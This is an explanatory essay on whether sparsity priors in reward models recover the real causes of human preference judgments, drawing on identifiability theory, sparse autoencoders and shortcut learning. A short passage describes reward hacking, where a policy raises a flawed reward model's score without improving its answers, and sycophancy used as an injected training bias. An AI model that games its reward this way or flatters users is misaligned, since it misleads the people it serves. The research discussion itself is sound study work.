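# Does a sparsity prior find the causes of human preference judgments?

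## Preference judgments, reward models and the meanings of "sparse" and "causal"

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, which does not by itself make its answers helpful or true. To steer it further, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each choice is a preference judgment. The developers use many of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on comparisons largely because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

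A preference judgment records which response won, but not why. Liu and colleagues use a pair of responses from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and it is always good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which is correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious, and any of these differences could explain the choice.

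Some researchers hope to narrow down the possible explanations of people's preferences with a sparsity prior, which is any assumption or penalty that favours explanations using few latent features. A latent feature is a property of a response, such as correctness or length, that researchers infer from the text or from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing the text). Researchers don't yet know whether the few features that remain are the ones that caused people's choices.

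### From pairs of responses to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that 82 people in 100 will choose A. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

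Training infers the unknown scores from recorded choices. It adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. With the scores above, this term is 0.20 if the person picks A and 1.70 if they pick B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

The scores usually come from a modified language model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes the standard design: a pretrained network converts the prompt and response into a vector of activations, and a "reward head", typically a single linear layer, converts that vector into one number. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries. Training only the head, with the network fixed, amounts to logistic regression on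 the difference between the two responses' vectors. The objective has no term for correctness or padding, so any direction in those 4,096 dimensions that helps predict the winner can receive a nonzero weight.

### Three places where sparsity can enter

"Sparse" means that most entries in a list are zero, and work on preferences applies the word to three different lists. To compare them, suppose a response has latent features z₁ to z_M and its reward is a weighted sum, r = w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M.

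In a sparse code, most entries of z are zero, so each response activates few features. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) apply this assumption to pairs of responses. Their method allows two responses to differ in 32 ways, and they assume that a given pair differs in about four. This is an assumption about the texts and doesn't limit how many features people care about. Movva and colleagues then estimate each interpretable feature's effect on people's choices, and their method doesn't force most of those effects to be zero.

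When the weights are sparse, most entries of w are zero, so the reward depends on few features however many a response contains. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who chooses a smartphone on price, camera and interface and hardly considers where it was made. The paper's model allows at most k of the d weights to be nonzero, and the paper proves that the number of comparisons needed then grows mainly with k instead of d. Enforcing that limit exactly (an "ℓ0" constraint) means searching through every subset of k features, which is infeasible in general. The practical substitute is an "ℓ1" penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

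With sparse supports, each annotator judges by their own short list of features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one person who judges by features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another who judges by features 3, 4 and 5. Features 3 and 4 can be picked out as the shared ones because the two people differ on the rest. The population need not be sparse, since a thousand annotators with five features each could together use hundreds.

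It is unclear how well the sparsity assumption fits real people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some participants based their decisions on very few features, while others used many. Those who used few still named relatively more features as relevant when asked, so self-reports are a poor way to check the assumption.

Evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the others. For example, a method can guarantee sparse codes while its reward head gives every feature some weight.

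### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for producing sparse codes is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations or embeddings as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder maps an activation vector x to a much longer list of features, z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative values by zero. A decoder then rebuilds the input as x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre. Training minimises

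‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Gao and colleagues preferred a variant called TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty term. They trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. The features have no names, so people, or more often another language model, read the texts that activate a feature and propose a description. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the method to a reward model and reports features including one for structured analytical content, such as calculations and programming, and one for ethical considerations, such as privacy.

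An SAE's loss contains no preference judgments, so its features are candidates for what people might respond to. Linking them to people's choices is a separate step, usually done by measuring correlations. Movva and colleagues note that they cannot be sure their features causally affect human preference.

### Drivers and correlates

A driver is a feature that changes people's judgments when an intervention changes it alone. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states this definition in terms of potential outcomes, a framework statisticians developed for medical and social experiments. A person would have made some choice for each pair of responses they might have seen, but the dataset contains only their choice for the pair they were shown. The effect of a feature is the difference between that recorded choice and the unrecorded one they would have made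 if only that feature had been different.

Researchers can learn about the missing choice by editing a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they show edited versions of the longer answer about the South African president to new groups of 100 people, always paired with the bare answer "Jacob Zuma".

| Edit to the longer answer | People who choose it | Status of the edited feature |
|---|---|---|
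| None | 90 | |
| Replace "Cyril Ramaphosa" with "Jacob Zuma" | 55 | Correctness: wanted driver |
| Delete the advice to check the latest sources | 80 | Closing advice: unwanted driver |
| Delete "As of my last update" | 90 | Opening phrase: non-causal correlate |

Correctness and the closing advice are both drivers because they affect people's choices. Correctness is a wanted driver because the developer also wants the reward to follow it. The advice is an unwanted driver if the developer regards it as padding. The opening phrase is a non-causal correlate because it has no effect on choices here but could still predict them across a large dataset, for instance if stronger models use it more often and also make fewer mistakes.

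Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this sort in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as list formatting or technical jargon. They also had the originals rewritten, so that both versions would show any side effects of rewriting. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. In the data used to train the reward models, both list formatting and jargon correlated with being chosen. In the edited pairs, the association was stronger for formatting and weaker for jargon. Formatting thus looks like a real cause of preference, while at least part of jargon's apparent appeal came from whatever accompanied it in ordinary responses.

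A feature can also drive judgments for one kind of prompt and not for another, or drive them in opposite directions for different kinds of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people plausibly want more of in a summary than in creative writing.

### Two different successes

The counts alone don't justify the label "unwanted" for the closing advice in the table. A developer who values caution about outdated information might want to reward that sentence, and the 80 and the 90 would be the same. Evidence can show what causes a judgment, but determining what ought to be rewarded also requires deciding which causes to endorse. A method can succeed at either task without the other. A reward model that recovered every cause perfectly would reward padding to the extent that people like it, while a developer who removes all influence of length may get a better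 reward without learning whether length sways people.

The literature often uses "causal" both for what makes an answer good and for what makes people prefer it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) call an attribute causal if it determines the quality of an answer, as factuality does, and spurious if it only correlates with preference, as they say length and formatting do. Yang and colleagues also class length as non-causal. These classifications are reasonable as descriptions of quality, but it is still a hypothesis that these attributes don't affect people's judgments, and the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that formatting does.

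### Identifiability and invariance

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer for it, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. In the Bradley-Terry model, pairwise judgments can determine differences in reward but never its absolute level, which is a harmless failure of identifiability. Adding 10 to the score of every response changes none of the differences, and so none of the predicted choices.

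A more serious problem is that different sets of features can produce the same reward. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fit a set of reward directions that all users share, with separate weights for each user. They note that applying any invertible transformation to the directions and undoing it in the weights leaves the rewards exactly the same. For example, let c be correctness and l be length, and suppose someone's reward is 2c + l. This equals 1.5(c + l) + 0.5(c − l), so no amount of data on this person's choices can show whether the "real" features are c and l or their sum and difference.

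A sparsity prior can break the tie if we add a second person whose reward is 2c. That reward uses one feature when written in terms of c and l, but two when written in terms of their sum and difference, so the prior favours c and l. If the second person instead cared only about c + l, the same prior would favour the sum and difference.

A feature is invariant if its relation to the judgment stays the same across people, datasets or edits. Srivastava and colleagues assume this of the attributes they call causal. They expect the link from those attributes to the reward to hold if the whole process is repeated with a different labeller or a different source of answers, whereas correlations involving spurious attributes may shift. Yang and colleagues call a trained model invariant if its score does not depend on the non-causal factors. Neither usage implies that an invariant feature is wanted,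 since a liking for bulleted lists could be the same everywhere.

### Shortcuts and reward hacking

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a reward model, a shortcut is an unwanted driver or a non-causal correlate that the score relies on. It may do no visible damage while the reward model only ranks ordinary responses, because the shortcut and real quality tend to occur together in those responses.

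Errors in a reward model do damage when a developer optimises a language model against its score. Reward hacking means raising that score without making responses better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. For example, a reward model might give 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for each cautionary sentence. A plain correct answer would then score 2 and a wrong one with five cautions 2.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that 62 people in 100 prefer the wrong answer. Few responses in the training data would have contained five cautions, so the error could easily go unnoticed until the language model began to produce them.

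### Three views of what sparsity achieves

On the identifiability view, each person judges by a few features, which differ partly from person to person, so only one set of shared features can sparsely explain everyone's choices. Ng and colleagues argue that, with enough diversity among annotators, these are the features that reflect people's true preferences.

On the shortcut view, a sparsity prior favours whatever predicts choices most compactly, and length or formatting is simpler to represent than correctness. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe neural networks as moving from simple spurious shortcuts to complex features only when the data justify the extra complexity. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term "survivor features" for traits such as verbosity that remain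 after training has compressed human values into a single score.

On the variation view, sparsity can produce features that people can name and edit one at a time, but it cannot show which of them would change a judgment. Finding that out requires data in which the features vary separately, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for targeted interventions on responses instead of passive data collection.

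## The case that sparsity identifies the shared drivers

A reward model can predict every recorded choice and still use the wrong features, because different sets of features can produce the same reward. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) proved that for linear models, maximum likelihood training gives identical predictions from two sets of features whenever one set is an invertible linear mixture of the other. Supporters of the identifiability view use sparsity to choose between such sets.

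### Rotated features

Suppose a person judges responses by correctness c and ignores length l. Their reward is 1·c + 0·l, so the weights are (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the two features with

u = 0.71c − 0.71l and v = 0.71c + 0.71l.

The same reward is now 0.71u + 0.71v. Every response has the same score as before, but the two sets of weights differ in sparsity.

| Measure | Weights on c and l: (1, 0) | Weights on u and v: (0.71, 0.71) |
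|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights (ℓ1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squared weights (ℓ2) | 1 | 1 |

Minimising the number of nonzero weights, or the ℓ1 sum, selects c and l. An ℓ2 penalty, another standard way to keep weights small, favours neither pair.

One person's judgments can't reliably show whether to choose separate features or mixtures of them. If someone gives correctness and length equal weight, the sparsity penalty would favor mixtures of the two. The argument works only with judgments from many people who each rely on a few features, and whose features differ.

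Lachapelle and colleagues showed in a simulation how much the axes matter. They generated data with 100 features, five of which affected the label, and fitted linear models with an ℓ1 or an ℓ2 penalty. With 25 training examples, the ℓ1 model explained more than half of the variation in new labels when given the original features, and almost none when given a random rotation of them. The ℓ2 model did badly on both. The ℓ1 model reached its best performance after 50 examples with the original features and 150 with the rotated ones. With 150 examples there was little difference in accuracy, so good predictions from a large dataset don't reveal whether a model has the right features.

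### Many tasks with short lists

The main theorem in the same paper turns the preference for sparse weights into a guarantee. It concerns many prediction tasks that share one set of m features, f(x). Each task has its own weights W, and its labels depend on the weighted sum W f(x). The features with nonzero weights form the task's support. A learner looks for new features, and new weights for every task, that fit all the labels as well as possible without letting any task use more features than it really does. The theorem guarantees that the learned features equal the true ones up to order and scale, provided that:

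- the distribution of the labels reveals the weighted sum behind them, as a normal distribution reveals its mean;
- the features vary enough that none is an exact linear combination of the others, although they may be strongly correlated;
- the tasks' weights span all m dimensions;
- tasks with the same support weight its features in varied proportions, so that exact cancellations have zero probability;
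- for every feature, the tasks that ignore it use all the other features between them (the coverage assumption).

If the learned features fit every task perfectly, they must be an invertible linear mixture of the true features, so each true feature is also a weighted sum of learned ones. Suppose one learned feature, g, has nonzero weight in the sums for both correctness and length. Any task that depends on correctness or length must then put nonzero weight on g, because exact cancellations have zero probability. If g appeared only in the sum for correctness, only tasks that depend on correctness would put weight on it. A task that depends on length but not correctness therefore has one more nonzero weight than necessary when g is in both sums.

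This extra weight can't be offset elsewhere, because a task never needs fewer learned features than true ones. The mixture is invertible, so every true feature can be paired with a different learned feature that is an ingredient of it. Under the coverage assumption, every pair of features has a task that uses one and ignores the other. Each learned feature must then be an ingredient of exactly one true feature, so the learned features can differ from the true ones only in order and scale.

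Having tasks that use different sets of features is not enough to identify those features unless the weights also vary. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of three tasks with weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which satisfy the coverage assumption. An invertible mixture of the three features changes these weights to (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Every task still uses two features, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the originals. This depends on the exact proportions of the weights. If many other tasks used the same pairs of features in other proportions, most of the zeros would disappear.

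Coverage itself is easy to achieve if tasks choose their features independently. When each of m features has probability p of being in a task's support, the chance that T tasks fail the coverage assumption is at most

m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))^T.

For six features with p = 0.5, 30 tasks bring this bound below 1%. For 100 features that each matter to 5% of people, getting below 1% takes about 284 people. But the calculation depends on independence. If everybody uses a particular feature, the assumption fails no matter how many people are included.

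### The 3D Shapes experiment

To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues used 3D Shapes, a set of synthetic images of a coloured object in a simple room. Six factors determine each image: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. For each task, they gave random weights to a random subset of the factors, half of them on average, and labelled 50 images with the weighted sum plus noise. They then trained a neural network to find features from which sparse linear models could predict the labels for all the tasks.

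The score is the average correlation between each true factor and the learned feature matched to it, so 1 means perfect recovery. With uncorrelated factors, the sparse method scored 0.99 and a version without a penalty scored 0.63. When the factors had a correlation of 0.9, the sparse method scored 0.96 and the best version with an ℓ2 penalty scored 0.79. A rival method that assumes independent features did much worse as the correlations grew. Handling correlated factors matters for preference data because correctness, length and detail often occur together.

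The researchers also tested cases that violated the coverage assumption. When the factors always appeared in fixed pairs, so that any task using one member of a pair also used the other, recovery remained fairly good. When every task used all six factors, the sparse method recovered them poorly, and did worse than the ℓ2 version. Predictions were very accurate in all these cases, so the usual check of accuracy on held-out data would have missed the failure. For the same reason, held-out accuracy cannot be used to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty.

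In another variation, the weights came from a distribution that makes many of them small but none exactly zero. The sparse method recovered the factors almost as well as before. This is encouraging for applying the method to people, who may care slightly about many things.

### Annotators as tasks

Ng and colleagues apply this reasoning to preference data by treating each annotator as a task. Annotator k gives a response the reward

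R_k = W^(k) Z + noise,

where Z lists the response's latent features and the weights W^(k) are nonzero only on the features in that annotator's support. The goal is narrower than recovering every feature. Ng and colleagues want only the features that belong to every annotator's support, which they call the shared latent variables.

Their Theorem 2 drops the coverage assumption, keeps the other four, and limits the number of shared features in the learned representation to the true number. Then the learned shared block is an invertible transformation of the true one, so it contains all the information in the true shared features and nothing else. But its individual features need not match individual true features.

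The theorem does not establish whether the shared features are good ones to reward. Corollary 1 makes that connection by assuming that every annotator uses all the non-spurious features (the wanted drivers) and that no spurious feature (an unwanted driver) is used by every annotator. The shared block then consists of exactly the non-spurious features.

Suppose the features in the paper's example, which has supports {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, are humour (1), bullet points (2), correctness (3), relevance (4) and politeness (5). The intersection is {3, 4}, so a reward model built on the shared block would score responses only on correctness and relevance. Two individuals would not satisfy the theorem, because two sets of weights cannot span five dimensions, but the example works if each support belongs to a large group of people who weight its features in different proportions.

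Suppose both groups also prefer longer answers, and let length be feature 6. The supports become {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, and their intersection is {3, 4, 6}. Theorem 2 still holds, and the method correctly recovers a block that includes length. But length violates the corollary's assumption that no spurious feature is common to all groups. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor that everyone considers would be indistinguishable from a true causal one.

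The theorem does not give a developer a way to find length inside the recovered block and delete it. Take two people with rewards 2c + l and c + 3l, where c is correctness and l is length. Written in terms of the sum c + l and the difference c − l, their weights are (1.5, 0.5) and (2, −1). Each person uses two features in either description, and the same is true of almost anyone else who cares about both correctness and length. The sparsity prior therefore does not distinguish between the two descriptions. If the learned features are mixtures like the sum and difference, deleting one could remove part of correctness and leave part of length.

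The multi-task theorem's coverage assumption means that a feature can be recovered individually only if some tasks ignore it. Corollary 1 requires everyone to use every wanted driver, so wanted drivers that satisfy it can be recovered only as a block. This matters little if the block contains nothing unwanted, because a reward model can use the block without knowing what each feature in it means. Otherwise, the developer needs other evidence to separate the unwanted features from the wanted ones.

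### How many annotators, and how alike

Ng and colleagues state their theorem for K annotators, but their proof does not show that any moderate K is enough. It averages over a probability distribution of annotators and, for each annotator, over the whole distribution of responses and rewards. It also requires that, among annotators with the same support, every particular set of weights has probability zero, which excludes any finite collection of weights. The optimisation uses the true number of features in each annotator's support and the true size of the shared block as limits, and a developer would know neither. The result therefore describes what an ideal learner could recover from unlimited annotators, and does not bound the error with 50 or 5,000.

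The requirement that everyone use every wanted driver also becomes harder to meet as the number of people grows. Suppose 99% of people respond to correctness and 90% respond to length, and a developer draws annotators at random and keeps only the features that all of them use.

| Annotators | Chance that correctness survives | Chance that length survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
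| 100 | 37% | less than 0.01% |

Adding annotators removes length from the set of features they all use, but it eventually removes correctness too. Someone who can't tell whether a piece of code works may judge it by its layout, and one such annotator is enough to remove correctness from the set. A developer could instead keep the features that most annotators use, but the theorem doesn't cover that rule, and a popular shortcut could satisfy it as easily as a driver the developer wants.

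Small effects cause the opposite problem, because the intersection includes any feature with a nonzero weight for everybody, however small the weight. If length sways some annotators a lot and the rest only a little, it is still in the shared block. The edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that formatting affects people's judgments on average, but some people may be indifferent to it. Neither theorem can show how much real annotators differ.

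The reward must also be linear in the features. That excludes a person who values detail only when the answer is correct, or who likes extra length only up to a point. Defining more specific features, such as "detail in a correct answer", can sometimes restore linearity, but it makes the list longer and the reward less sparse. Lachapelle and colleagues leave nonlinear predictors to future work.

Theorem 2 also does not apply directly to ordinary preference data, because it concerns numerical rewards from each annotator, while a preference judgment records only which of two responses won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice probabilities determine the differences in reward between responses, so a version of the argument that uses these differences seems likely to work. It would still need many judgments from each annotator, so it could not be applied to a dataset that doesn't record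 who made each choice.

### Experiments with a known spurious attribute

The paper's experiments test a different theorem, which uses neither sparsity nor differences between annotators. Theorem 1 covers the case in which a developer already knows the spurious attribute and can measure it, for instance by counting words. It divides the latent features into those that are statistically independent of the attribute and those that depend on it. If the attribute has at least two values, and changing it alters the distribution of the dependent features enough, the data identify the independent features as a block.

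Ng and colleagues used this result to build CARD (causal reward disentanglement). It trains an autoencoder that converts text into two blocks of features and reconstructs the text from them. A penalty discourages any dependence between one block and the known attribute, and the reward model takes only that block as input. On synthetic data with 20,000 samples for each of two attribute values, the true and learned blocks predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

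They then tested CARD on two text datasets with an artificial bias. For sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), they used questions in which the user suggests an answer. They inserted "Yes, you are right." mostly into preferred responses in the training data and varied this association in the test data. For concept bias, they used shoe reviews and arranged the training data so that positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They compared CARD with methods including CRM, an earlier method that penalises dependence on a known attribute without first separating the features.

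| Worst accuracy across the test sets | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model did worse than chance because it had learned an association that the test data reversed. CARD avoided most of that loss in accuracy. In the sycophancy test, its accuracy of 0.63 was within 0.05 of that of a model trained without the inserted phrase, which suggests that the score is modest because the task is difficult for these small models.

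On the shoe reviews, however, a reward model that used both of CARD's blocks, including the supposedly spurious one, had a worst accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement therefore came with the new representation. Discarding the supposedly spurious block added another 0.05. It had a clearer effect on a separate measure of reliance on the colour and size concepts, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

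Theorem 1 also makes the strong assumption that every feature that depends on the known attribute is spurious. In real responses, thorough answers tend to be longer, so thoroughness depends on length and would be wrongly classed as spurious. Even in the sycophancy data, the inserted phrase accompanied correct answers by design, so correctness was not independent of it.

In both tests, the correct answer or the review's true sentiment determined the preferred response, and the researchers added a correlate that had no influence on that label. They did not test whether CARD could remove something that does influence people's preferences, or whether a shared block can be identified from several annotators with different supports. The paper therefore proves the sparsity theorem for preferences but does not test it directly on data. The closest evidence is the 3D Shapes experiment, which used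 synthetic tasks and supports chosen by the researchers.

### Sparse mechanisms and sparse interventions

Other identifiability theorems apply sparsity to how features change, rather than to the weights people give them. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) consider features that depend on only a few earlier features or a few recorded actions. Their example is a series of images of a tree, a robot and a ball, along with the robot's actions. An action directly affects few of the objects' positions, so the sparsest graph of influences helps separate the positions. Some features may remain mixed, depending on the graph.

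The method requires a time series or a record of the actions, and it assumes that features have no immediate causal effects on each other. Preference data fit these conditions poorly, because a finished response is not a time series of its features, and adding a caution to it immediately makes it longer.

Sparse interventions are another way to identify the shared drivers. In *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023) assume that researchers collect data in several environments and hold some features constant in each. Those features have zero variance in the true description, but mixing them with other features usually makes them vary, so the description with the fewest varying features is the right one. The equivalent for preference data would be one set of responses of equal length, another with no formatting, and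 so on.

This theorem requires that the observed data be a linear mixture of the features. It also requires a coverage condition of the same form as the multi-task theorem's. For each feature, every other feature must be free to vary in at least one of the environments that hold the first constant. If researchers can choose the interventions, 2⌈log₂ d⌉ environments can be enough for d features. For 64 features, that is 12 environments, compared with 64 if each environment held only one feature constant.

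*Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) does not require such strict interventions and allows nonlinear mixing. It assumes instead that the causal influences change sufficiently across many domains, and it looks for the sparsest network of dependencies among the features. With n features and M links in that network, their condition requires 2n + M + 1 sufficiently different domains, so 20 features with 30 links would need 71. Even then, a feature can remain mixed with a neighbour that is linked to all of that feature's other neighbours.

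Each of these theorems uses sparsity to interpret changes already in the data. The changes come from actions, time, interventions or different domains, or, in the theorem of Ng and colleagues, from differences between annotators. None of them shows that a preference for short explanations is enough to recover the true features from a single pool of comparisons. Whether the sparse codes of an SAE are unique is a separate question.

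### Fewer comparisons

There is also a statistical case for sparsity that makes no attempt to discover the features. Yao and colleagues take a fixed list of d features as given and ask how accurately n comparisons can determine a reward that uses only k of them. They measure the average squared error in the predicted difference in reward between two responses. Without sparsity, the best achievable error in the worst case is proportional to d/n. With sparsity, it is proportional to

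(k/n) log(d/k).

If 92 of 2,048 features matter, k log(d/k) is about 285. Ignoring constants, the sparse method then needs roughly a seventh as many comparisons as a method that doesn't assume sparsity to reach the same error. The ℓ1 penalty comes close to this rate if no small group of features is nearly a copy of others. Without that condition, its guarantee weakens to an error proportional to √(k log d / n).

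The benefit also appeared with real preference data. Yao and colleagues trained only the final layer of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The ℓ1 penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9%. They compared the penalty only with no penalty, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from sparsity and how much from simply keeping the weights small.

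A lower prediction error does not show that a method has selected the right causes. Suppose length and thoroughness nearly always rise together in the training responses. A reward model could give all its weight to length instead of thoroughness, and its predictions on those responses would hardly change. Yao and colleagues prove the stronger result that the ℓ1 method also estimates the weights themselves accurately when the features are sufficiently distinct. But these are weights on the features the method was given, and if those features mix correctness with length, accurate weights on them do not separate the two.

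This is a serious limitation for the final layer of a language model, whose 2,048 numbers are not guaranteed to have individual meanings. In the experiments, the ℓ1 penalty kept about 4.5% of the weights (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. The penalty was weaker for the larger dataset, in line with the theory, which allowed more weights to remain. Because the counts depend on the penalty's strength, they cannot be used to estimate how many things people care about.

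### Are causes usually few?

All these arguments assume that a sparse description of people's judgments exists. Everyday causal reasoning gives one reason to expect this. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that most events in people's lives have one or a few identifiable causes when described in suitable terms. A physicist could explain a broken vase through the interactions of countless molecules, but for most purposes it is enough to say that the cat knocked it off the shelf. People also have limited attention and working memory, and they tend to explain events through a few interacting things.

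The vase example supports the idea behind the rotation argument, because the same event has a short explanation in one set of variables and a very long one in another. It is weaker evidence that preference judgments are sparse. A comparison of two essays may involve accuracy, tone, structure and many small details, and an overall impression need not have a single cause like the cat. Lange and Kording caution that Occam's razor is a useful heuristic that may not always lead to true conclusions.

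Limited attention also doesn't ensure that the few features people use are the ones a developer wants. A hurried annotator can see at a glance which answer is longer or has clearer headings, while checking the facts may take several minutes. If most annotators save time in the same way, the features they share will be the easily visible ones.

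## The case that sparsity favours compact shortcuts

Supporters of the shortcut view expect a sparsity prior to replace the intended drivers of judgments with a shortcut whenever the shortcut is more compact, meaning it predicts judgments equally well with fewer features. For example, a response's length is a single number, while its accuracy can depend on dozens of separate facts. The sparsity penalty alone can cause this substitution, and so can the order in which neural networks learn.

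### Nine drivers and one cue

Suppose the true quality of a response is the sum of nine independent features, each with variance 1, such as the accuracy of nine separate facts. People's judgments depend only on this total, so all nine features are wanted drivers. A tenth feature, such as the amount of jargon, also has variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.8 with the total. It is a non-causal correlate, because adding jargon to a response would change neither its quality nor anyone's judgment of it.

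The total has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The covariance between the cue and the total is therefore 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, or about 0.27 per driver if the drivers share it equally.

Suppose a developer may use only one feature to predict the total. The cue explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, while any true driver explains one ninth, or 11%, so the best one-feature model uses the cue. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, when more features are allowed. The last column shows how the models that include the cue perform if its correlation with quality vanishes in new data.

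| Budget | Drivers only | Cue plus drivers | Cue plus drivers, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The cue stays in the best subset for every budget up to seven because it carries some information about all the drivers the model leaves out. At a budget of eight, the model leaves out too little for the cue to represent, so the cue drops out.

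A negative R² means that a model does worse than always predicting the average. The cue-only model predicts 2.4 times the cue. Once the cue is unrelated to quality, the variance of its predictions (5.76) adds to the variance of quality (9), so the average squared error is 14.76 and R² is 1 − 14.76/9 = −0.64. With a budget of seven, including the cue raises R² by only 0.01 on the original data and lowers it by 0.42 after the change, so testing on held-out data from the original source would favour the wrong model.

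An ordinary regression on all ten features doesn't make this mistake. With ample data, it gives each driver a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0, because the drivers account for the total exactly. The error therefore comes from the budget, not the data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a general version of this for linear regression. Without a penalty, and with many more examples than features, the fitted model learns almost no association between the spurious feature and the label. With an ℓ2 penalty, it does learn one. The usual way of choosing the penalty strength, which is to minimize error on data from the original source, doesn't remove the problem. They proved that the strength chosen this way lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature.

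Dropping the penalty is not always enough, however. Suppose the measurement of each driver contains independent noise with a quarter of the driver's variance. Ordinary regression then gives the cue a weight of about 0.98, no matter how much data it has, because the cue now adds information about the total. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists noisy relevant features among the reasons models learn shortcuts. Features inferred from a language model's activations are likely to be noisy.

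With a budget of one, deleting the cue by hand would lower R² on the original data from 0.64 to 0.11. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that deleting a spurious feature can increase the error in a closely related case, where that feature is an exact weighted sum of the relevant ones.

The example doesn't contradict the multi-task theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, which allows each task as many features as it uses. With a budget of nine, the best subset is the nine drivers. The error comes from setting the budget too low, which a developer who doesn't know the number of drivers could easily do.

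### Why the lasso keeps the cue

The lasso, which is linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty, sets no limit on the number of features. It minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. One might expect it to drop the cue once it has enough data to estimate all nine drivers accurately.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition under which this happens. They called it the irrepresentable condition:

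|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)| < 1.

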